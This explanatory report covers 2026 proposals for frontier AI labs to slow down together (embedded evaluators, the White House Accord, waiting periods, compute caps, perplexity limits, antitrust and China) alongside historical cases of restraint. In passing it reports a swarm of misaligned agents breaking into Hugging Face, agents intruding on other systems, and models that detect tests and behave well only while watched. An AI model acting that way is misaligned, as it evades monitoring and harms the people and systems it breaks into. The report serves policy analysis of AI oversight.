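The developer who writes Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will necessarily know when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that labs refine a model for some time after pretraining it, so Anthropic might have finished one run and spent the six weeks on refinement it would have done anyway.

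Tech Trenches nonetheless accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in the S-1 would carry legal risk. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post expects an employee would expose a fake pause. These are reasons to believe the delay happened, but they don't establish how much longer Anthropic waited than it otherwise would have.

Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings so often come close to a product launch or fundraising event, but admits to having no proof that anyone timed them. In 2026 Anthropic released models every few weeks and prepared the largest share offering on record, so a warning on almost any date would have been close to one or the other.

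The 14-day rule is even harder to verify. A prospectus can disclose a late training run, but a few agents working on the wrong project could breach the waiting period. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, and much of that work, such as finding out why a model makes mistakes, can also make the next model more capable. The company has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee. They could check the records of which jobs each new model ran against the date its training ended, but according to Tech Trenches, Amodei does not say that anyone will.

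## Attempts by AI developers and governments to slow down together

A lab that keeps going only because its rivals do should welcome a slowdown that binds everyone. Since 2023, campaigners, governments and labs have proposed several joint commitments that test this, though among the early ones only the first included a call to slow down.

| Attempt | Who took part | What it asked for or promised | How outsiders could check |
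|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and more than 30,000 signatories | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | The letter called for a verifiable pause but named no inspector |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta | Tests before release, protection of model weights, shared information about risks | From what the companies published |
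| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Joint safety research and shared good practice | From what the forum published |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI | Published limits on severe risks, and no development or deployment of a model that would exceed them | From each company's own safety framework |

None of the leading labs agreed to the pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If that was his reason at the time, he would have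 rejected the pause even if every rival had accepted it.

The later promises were easier to make, and companies kept them unevenly. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues scored 16 companies' public conduct against the White House commitments. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The scores count only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero could still have had good security, but a rival deciding whether to trust its promise couldn't tell from its public conduct.

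The Seoul commitments came closest to limiting development, but each company set its own limits and could change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the safety report it had apparently promised.

OpenAI meanwhile kept asking for stronger measures. In November 2025, it wanted labs to agree on shared safety principles and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics" (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). By June 2026, it wanted an international body that could slow AI development (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). Neither request included a limit that a rival could accept or refuse.

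### Nine hours in September

Amodei's essay, published on September 12, 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

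He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators lasting access close to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other steps depended on other people, several of whom replied that day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

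Only Altman's reply contained a promise, and it covered the evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis's endorsement had no visible effect on Google's releases that autumn. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the same month that the company was seeing "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

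The replies fit the race argument, but the executives also had political reasons to speak up. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

### How much the evaluators can see

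Embedded evaluators would let a lab prove that it has kept a promise, though they would not slow development themselves. This proof matters most if labs are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine how a lab trains its models as well as its finished products, so they could see research that never leads to a release.

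By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised. He writes that even a well-meaning lab has trade secrets, and that protecting them makes the arrangement expensive and annoying. This is one critic's judgement, but METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn was heavily redacted, which suggests that the difficulty is real.

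An evaluator who worked at several labs could apply the same standard to each and vouch for them without publishing their secrets. But the evaluator would also know every lab's best methods, which gives the labs a reason to restrict the evaluator's access.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee supervise all of this.

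The Accord is voluntary. Companies may choose their own auditors, and there is no common method of testing, although the signatories agreed to meet and develop standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

On December 3, the companies and the administration set dates. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

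An auditor could find out whether a lab's monitors catch agents that break into other systems, which is useful when thousands of agents do research. But the controls don't limit how much research AI does or how fast, so a lab could comply fully and still automate all of its research. The Accord could make a later limit easier to enforce, because auditors would already be inside the companies.

### A legal waiting period

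Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to hold back models whose safeguards have fallen behind their abilities. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei says companies should assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block either step, or a public release, through a defined administrative process.

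The speed limit is the part aimed directly at automated research. For 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Labs have used models for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. A law banning automated research would have to specify which of these tasks it covered. A waiting period would allow all of them, as long as the lab used a model that people had had time to study.

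A lab could still split one large advance into several small ones and claim that none was significant. If the law exempted safety research, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, a lab could also describe work on capabilities as safety research. Rivals see only public releases, so they could not detect either tactic. An evaluator could read the computing records, but would still have to judge what each job was for.

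Critics also doubt that the 14-day wait is long enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the lower speed to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop.

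Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add up to 12 weeks, and waiting 90 days would add up to almost a year and a half, though the true delay would be shorter. Lifland's group estimates that the true delay under the 60-to-90-day rule would be a few months. The group likes the method and wants a longer waiting period.

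### Caps on research computing

Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research. Labs could still automate as much as they liked, but if experiments need a lot of computing, a thousand agents sharing a fixed supply of chips would soon be waiting for results, as human researchers do now. The limit would work badly if agents learned to get more out of small experiments.

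The group prefers caps to letting a lab proceed once it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgement calls. It is much easier to settle whether a lab has exceeded a set number of chip-hours, provided that someone can count them.

Outsiders can estimate a lab's total computing power fairly well, because large data centres are hard to hide and chip sales leave records. But they can't see how the lab divides it between research and serving customers. The same chips can do both, so a lab could report research as customer service. It could also rent extra capacity through another company. To check, a rival would need the lab's job records, those of its cloud providers, or an evaluator who had read both.

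Better algorithms would also weaken a cap over time. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace steady. Tenobrus therefore prefers a limit based on what models achieve to one based on computing alone, though not necessarily the limit OpenAI has proposed.

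### Limits based on perplexity

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggests that labs agree not to pass a certain level of perplexity until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not trained on and, before each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next one. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

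log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. The middle columns below convert OpenAI's figures on the usual assumption of natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to this level |
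|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

Small changes in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, have accompanied large changes in ability, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki takes this as a reason to set limits in advance. He thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply whether people or AI agents had made the advances, so regulators would not have to measure how much of a lab's research was automated.

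Pachocki lists four problems with the measure himself:

- Labs train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining, most notably the use of step-by-step reasoning.
- Some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that floor, smaller gains in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence.

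Perplexity's most serious omission may be the effect of later training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and is far more capable. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, scores about as well as GPT-5.5. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with other measurements, and a limit would have to rely heavily on them.

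Scores are hard to compare even among labs that want to be honest, because models divide text into tokens differently and shorter tokens are usually easier to predict. Outsiders also cannot reproduce OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief also says that labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

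A lab trying to stay under a limit could test its model on harder text, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and improve the model by other means. Rivals could not check a model kept inside the company. An evaluator could test every lab's models on the same secret passages and measure the error per character instead of per token. That would remove much of the problem with comparing models by token, but a lab whose training data happened to resemble the passages would still have an advantage.

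Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify which safety milestone would lift the limit, how to measure that milestone or who would verify it. Pachocki's one example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI did give up some secrecy by publishing the figures, which show competitors how far its pretraining has come.

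### Safeguards at each threshold

On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed two principles for common standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The second is that labs should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

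OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its example is the pause in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI presents this pause as a sacrifice, but it followed the company's own security failures. The complaint fits a stag hunt, in which a lab does best to cooperate if the others do, better than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains by breaking an agreement whether or not the others keep it, so it has little use for knowing what they are doing.

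OpenAI's second principle resembles what 16 companies had promised in Seoul, except that labs would share a threshold and a test that no lab could rewrite by itself. OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce them or what role governments would play. Amodei would let the government block a model that fails testing.

Of the four proposals, this one makes it easiest for a lab to deceive its rivals. A lab could choose easy tests or leave out failures, and its rivals would see only the report. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game, and he notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law alongside the one it uses itself. An evaluator could get better evidence by planting known misbehaviour in the logs and checking whether the lab's monitors caught it.

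Even an honest lab can be wrong about whether its safeguards work. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could then pass every one.

### Competition law

Agreements between AI developers to slow down together may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on limiting output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. An existing law gives some joint research partial protection. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

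Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI). They claim that the companies made the subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence of coordination includes the replies of September 12 and the July staff statement about competitive pressure. If companies can be sued for publicly agreeing that they should all slow down, lawyers will advise them to say less.

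*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

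Other officials think the labs exaggerate the obstacle. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks. That policy covers technical information about threats, so it would help labs warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it offers much less reassurance to companies that want to agree on release dates or the pace of research.

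The legal risk therefore depends on how the labs coordinate a slowdown. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic, for its article *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, that the labs had put themselves in a difficult position by making slowness the aim. He said they could have developed joint safety procedures and let delayed releases follow as a side effect. David Lawrence, formerly of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law allows restrictions needed for a legitimate joint purpose.

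AI labs that agreed on a minimum safety standard might be tempted to treat it as a maximum, as carmakers did in Europe. The carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

A statute would avoid most of the antitrust risk. If Congress ordered every frontier lab to wait 60 days, the labs would not have to agree on anything with each other. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman welcomed federal rules in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, but did not think the work had to wait for them or for an antitrust exemption. That is true of using evaluators and publishing data, but the lawyers are worried about a joint cap on research.

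### Chinese developers

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. In the first essay, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects that had not slowed pull ahead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Once the United States had used up its lead, further delay would require China's agreement.

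Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast self-improvement, and that doing so could make it much safer. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

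Counting missiles is easier than inspecting research, though. A government could hide a violation of a waiting period in any data centre, and a Chinese state laboratory, or an American one that does military work, seems unlikely to give evaluators the kind of access employees have.

The US and Chinese governments have begun with much smaller steps. After a summit in late September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, which it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel doesn't commit either country to slow down, but it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. It also gives officials practice at exchanging information that they may later need to verify a limit.

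The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from stealing or copying American models. These measures would lengthen America's lead and so allow it a longer slowdown, but they also make the offer of cooperation less attractive. China Daily, a state newspaper, responded to the essay by saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global."

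### Washington, and the charge of self-interest

The labs want help from President Trump, who does not share their fears. After the September essay, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" and rejected calls for regulation. Within three weeks he had signed the Accord and agreed to the hotline, so his opposition to slowing down did not rule out audits or talks. No binding limit on the pace of AI can pass unless he changes his position or Congress has enough votes to override him.

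Some of his allies suspect the labs' motives. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would prove they only wanted favourable rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that established labs can afford large legal teams and would use the rules to keep out new competitors. He adds that Amodei's long writing on aligning AI never discusses how to align the officials who would control it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* questions proposals for regulation from someone with so much money at stake.

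Anthropic's later delay and OpenAI's pause in September partly meet Sacks's challenge. Whether the objection about newcomers holds depends on the rule. Mandatory audits and licences cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so they can protect large ones. A waiting period or a perplexity threshold for the most advanced models does the opposite, because it stops the leaders first and lets everyone behind them continue until they reach the same point. A cap on research computing falls in between, since it constrains the labs with the most chips but could preserve a lead in skill.

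Amodei's other requests make the charge less convincing. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he wants companies that comply with the rules to still face lawsuits over harm they cause. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite on both. He also says nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

### Pacing or pausing

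Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland argues that the early pause the AI Futures Project wants would buy time and help the United States negotiate an international slowdown by showing China that it was serious. If the talks failed because China's leaders were determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down by other means.

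The two sides disagree most about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Most of that time might fit within the American lead over China, especially if chip controls lengthened the lead. Lifland expects the work to take many years, and he does not believe that using AI to speed up safety research will shorten this to one or two. By his estimate, no slowdown by the US alone can be long enough, so the plan depends mainly on China's agreement. Amodei treats that agreement as the last step and accepts that it may never happen.

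Neither Lifland nor Amodei has much evidence for his estimate of how long the safety work will take, because nobody has aligned a system smarter than people and measured how long it took. If Lifland is too pessimistic, a long pause would delay cures and other benefits for years. Amodei's slowdown would end before the safety work was finished if he is too optimistic.

It is also unclear whether Amodei would accept a pause that everyone joined. His first reason would no longer apply if China stopped too, but the other two would. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. His answer would help show whether the company keeps building because of the race or for its own reasons.

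## How rivals in other technologies did or did not hold back

Scientists, companies and governments have faced similar choices over other technologies. The five cases here differ in how much the rivals stood to gain by carrying on and how easily they could catch each other cheating. They are well-known cases chosen for those differences, so the number in which restraint succeeded can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds in general.

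### A pause that biologists kept

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless bacterium might acquire genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance and then escape from the laboratory. In April 1974 Paul Berg, who had helped make one of the first hybrid molecules, met a small group of colleagues at MIT. In an open letter published in *Science* on July 26, they asked researchers to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

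The conference on recombinant DNA met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers, officials and reporters. They had little data on the dangers, but they concluded that the research should resume under strict guidelines, though some prominent participants objected. The US National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines in 1976.

No law required the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, and nobody inspected laboratories. Berg (2004) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed it anyway. He organised the Asilomar conference and is proud of it, and he might not have known about a secret experiment. But biologists were rewarded mainly for publishing their experiments, and publishing would have exposed a breach of the pause, so they had little to gain by cheating in secret.

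The pause was also short, covered only some experiments and had a planned end. Berg adds that the participants wanted the science to move forward and preferred to write the rules before somebody else did. He doubts that the same approach would settle later disputes, partly because more people now have money at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes even around the early experiments, but in 1974 nobody was yet selling a product made with the technique.

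The danger that led the scientists to stop seems to have been mostly imaginary. Researchers have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments, and Berg knows of no documented harm to public health. People who distrust pauses can fairly cite this. But the biologists could not have known it in 1974, and the precaution delayed their work by about seven months.

### What the nuclear powers could detect

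Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. That summer, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). President Eisenhower then offered to halt American tests for a year from October 31 if the others did the same. All three countries carried out final tests before the pause began.

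The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted almost three years without a treaty. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union started testing again. President Kennedy later said that the Soviets had been preparing in secret for months. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests (Kimball and Boese, 2013, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

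The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly, after preparing in secret, which gave it a head start. Detection could show the other side that the pause was over, but it did not penalize the country that left. AI labs could similarly plan their experiments during a pause and run them all when it ended. The collapse also made the next informal deal harder to reach. In his January 1963 *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy ruled out "again accepting an indefinite moratorium on testing".

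Negotiators had been trying to ban all nuclear tests by treaty. Underground tests were the obstacle because instruments could mistake them for earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor. They first asked for about 20 inspections a year and eventually considered as few as five. The Soviets offered two or three, then none. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. He also wrote in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". A rival that refuses inspection may be hiding weakness rather than a violation. An AI lab that is behind its competitors would have the same reason to keep evaluators out.

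In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. They agreed in only ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's tests without entering its territory. The ban reduced fallout, which was the negotiators' main aim. France and China did not join, and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

But the treaty held partly because it restricted so little. Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese think that ending the most visible explosions also weakened public pressure for a complete ban. A limit on releasing AI models could have the same effect. Rivals could easily check it and the public might welcome it, while automated research continued inside the labs.

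### A treaty without inspectors

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and had destroyed its stocks by mid-1971. Britain had proposed a treaty that would ban research on such weapons and provide for verification, but the Americans and the Soviets removed both provisions from the final text, according to slides published by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

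Around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began a much more ambitious weapons programme, which used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them disguised as civilian. The Atlantic Council puts the staff at around 60,000.

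Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials denied it. The programme's full scale came out only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Even then, the American and British governments at first raised the matter in private, to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that President Boris Yeltsin admitted violating the treaty in 1992 and ordered the programme to end. Later attempts to add inspections to the treaty failed, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons threats, points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make such weapons, which is partly why verification is hard.

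Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union cheated, and the answer affects what might have stopped it. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) suggests that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat too. In that case the two countries were in something like a stag hunt, and inspectors might have reassured them both. Some support comes from *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), which reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think a false belief about American anthrax may have led the Soviets to expand their own production. American agents had spread the story that the United States was keeping a secret programme.

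According to slides from CISSM, none of the available Politburo documents mentions the American deception and no informant had heard of it, which casts doubt on that account. The slides suggest that the Soviet Union had a less defensive motive and saw the end of the American programme as a chance to get ahead. A government with that motive is in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty would deter it.

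Soviet biologists had a reason to promote work on biological weapons whatever the Americans were doing. Their country had fallen behind in genetics, and Zilinskas describes how they decided to "play the military card" to get the new techniques funded. The KGB nevertheless told scientists in the weapons programme that the United States was doing the same work, but never showed them evidence. People can cite a rival to justify work they want done for other reasons, so similar explanations from AI labs call for caution.

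### When limits created a market

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, fought regulation for years.

Companies can lose market share when they restrain a product before their rivals do. In the 1970s, American consumers and regulators turned against CFCs in aerosols, while European governments let their producers carry on. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market as a result, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

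British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont came out in support of international limits on CFCs. Its scientists had concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer, and the company expected strict American rules anyway. Maxwell and Briscoe also stress DuPont's financial motive. CFCs had become barely profitable, and companies expected to sell the substitutes for 5 to 10 times as much. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed limits on every producer to create a market for the substitutes.

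DuPont's European rivals feared that the company had changed sides because it had already made a breakthrough in substitutes. Governments also protected their own companies. According to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, the Europeans proposed to control only production. They exported about 40 percent of what they made, so they could have met a cap by cutting exports while keeping their home markets fully supplied.

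In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of ozone-depleting CFCs by about 2000. Later revisions required a full phase-out. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that the treaty also removed the advantage of staying outside by banning trade in the chemicals between members and non-members. Poorer countries got more time to comply, and help from a fund that had reached $4 billion by 2019. Every country eventually joined. Frank Biermann, a professor at Utrecht University, says in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* that it is still unclear whether the money or the trade restrictions did more.

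Companies kept competing after the agreement, but their competition began to help the treaty. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how 13 producers pooled their safety tests of possible substitutes while racing to sell them. In 1989 DuPont said it would start commercial production of one substitute by the end of 1990, months ahead of its British rival ICI. Most producers ignored warnings that some substitutes might cause other problems, and several turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

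AI labs have no equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes, since nothing they could sell would earn more if everyone automated research more slowly. The closest equivalent might be unusually good tools for monitoring AI agents. A lab that had them would gain from a rule that made such tools compulsory. It would probably support the rule sincerely, but its competitors would probably suspect that it wanted to sell them the tools.

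### A norm that hardened after a breach

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. Scientists at an international summit said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to try this in patients until the risks were better understood and there was broad agreement that it was acceptable. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that he had done it anyway and that twin girls had been born.

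Other scientists condemned He Jiankui almost at once for creating gene-edited babies. In March 2019 a group of them called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on clinical use of heritable gene editing, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A third international summit on human genome editing, held in London in 2023, again called the practice unacceptable. By then, no other scientist had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby.

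He revealed his own violation because he wanted the credit, as the biologists of 1974 would have had to do. Others also had little temptation to break the rules, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Though serious for the children, the first violation left everyone else time to tighten the rules. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 similarly led several AI labs to become more careful. People can learn this way only if they can recover from the first accident.

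### Races against rivals who were not there

Most of Belfield's essay is about two occasions when brilliant people sped up a dangerous technology to beat an opponent who was not really racing, so they had no competitor to agree on restraint with.

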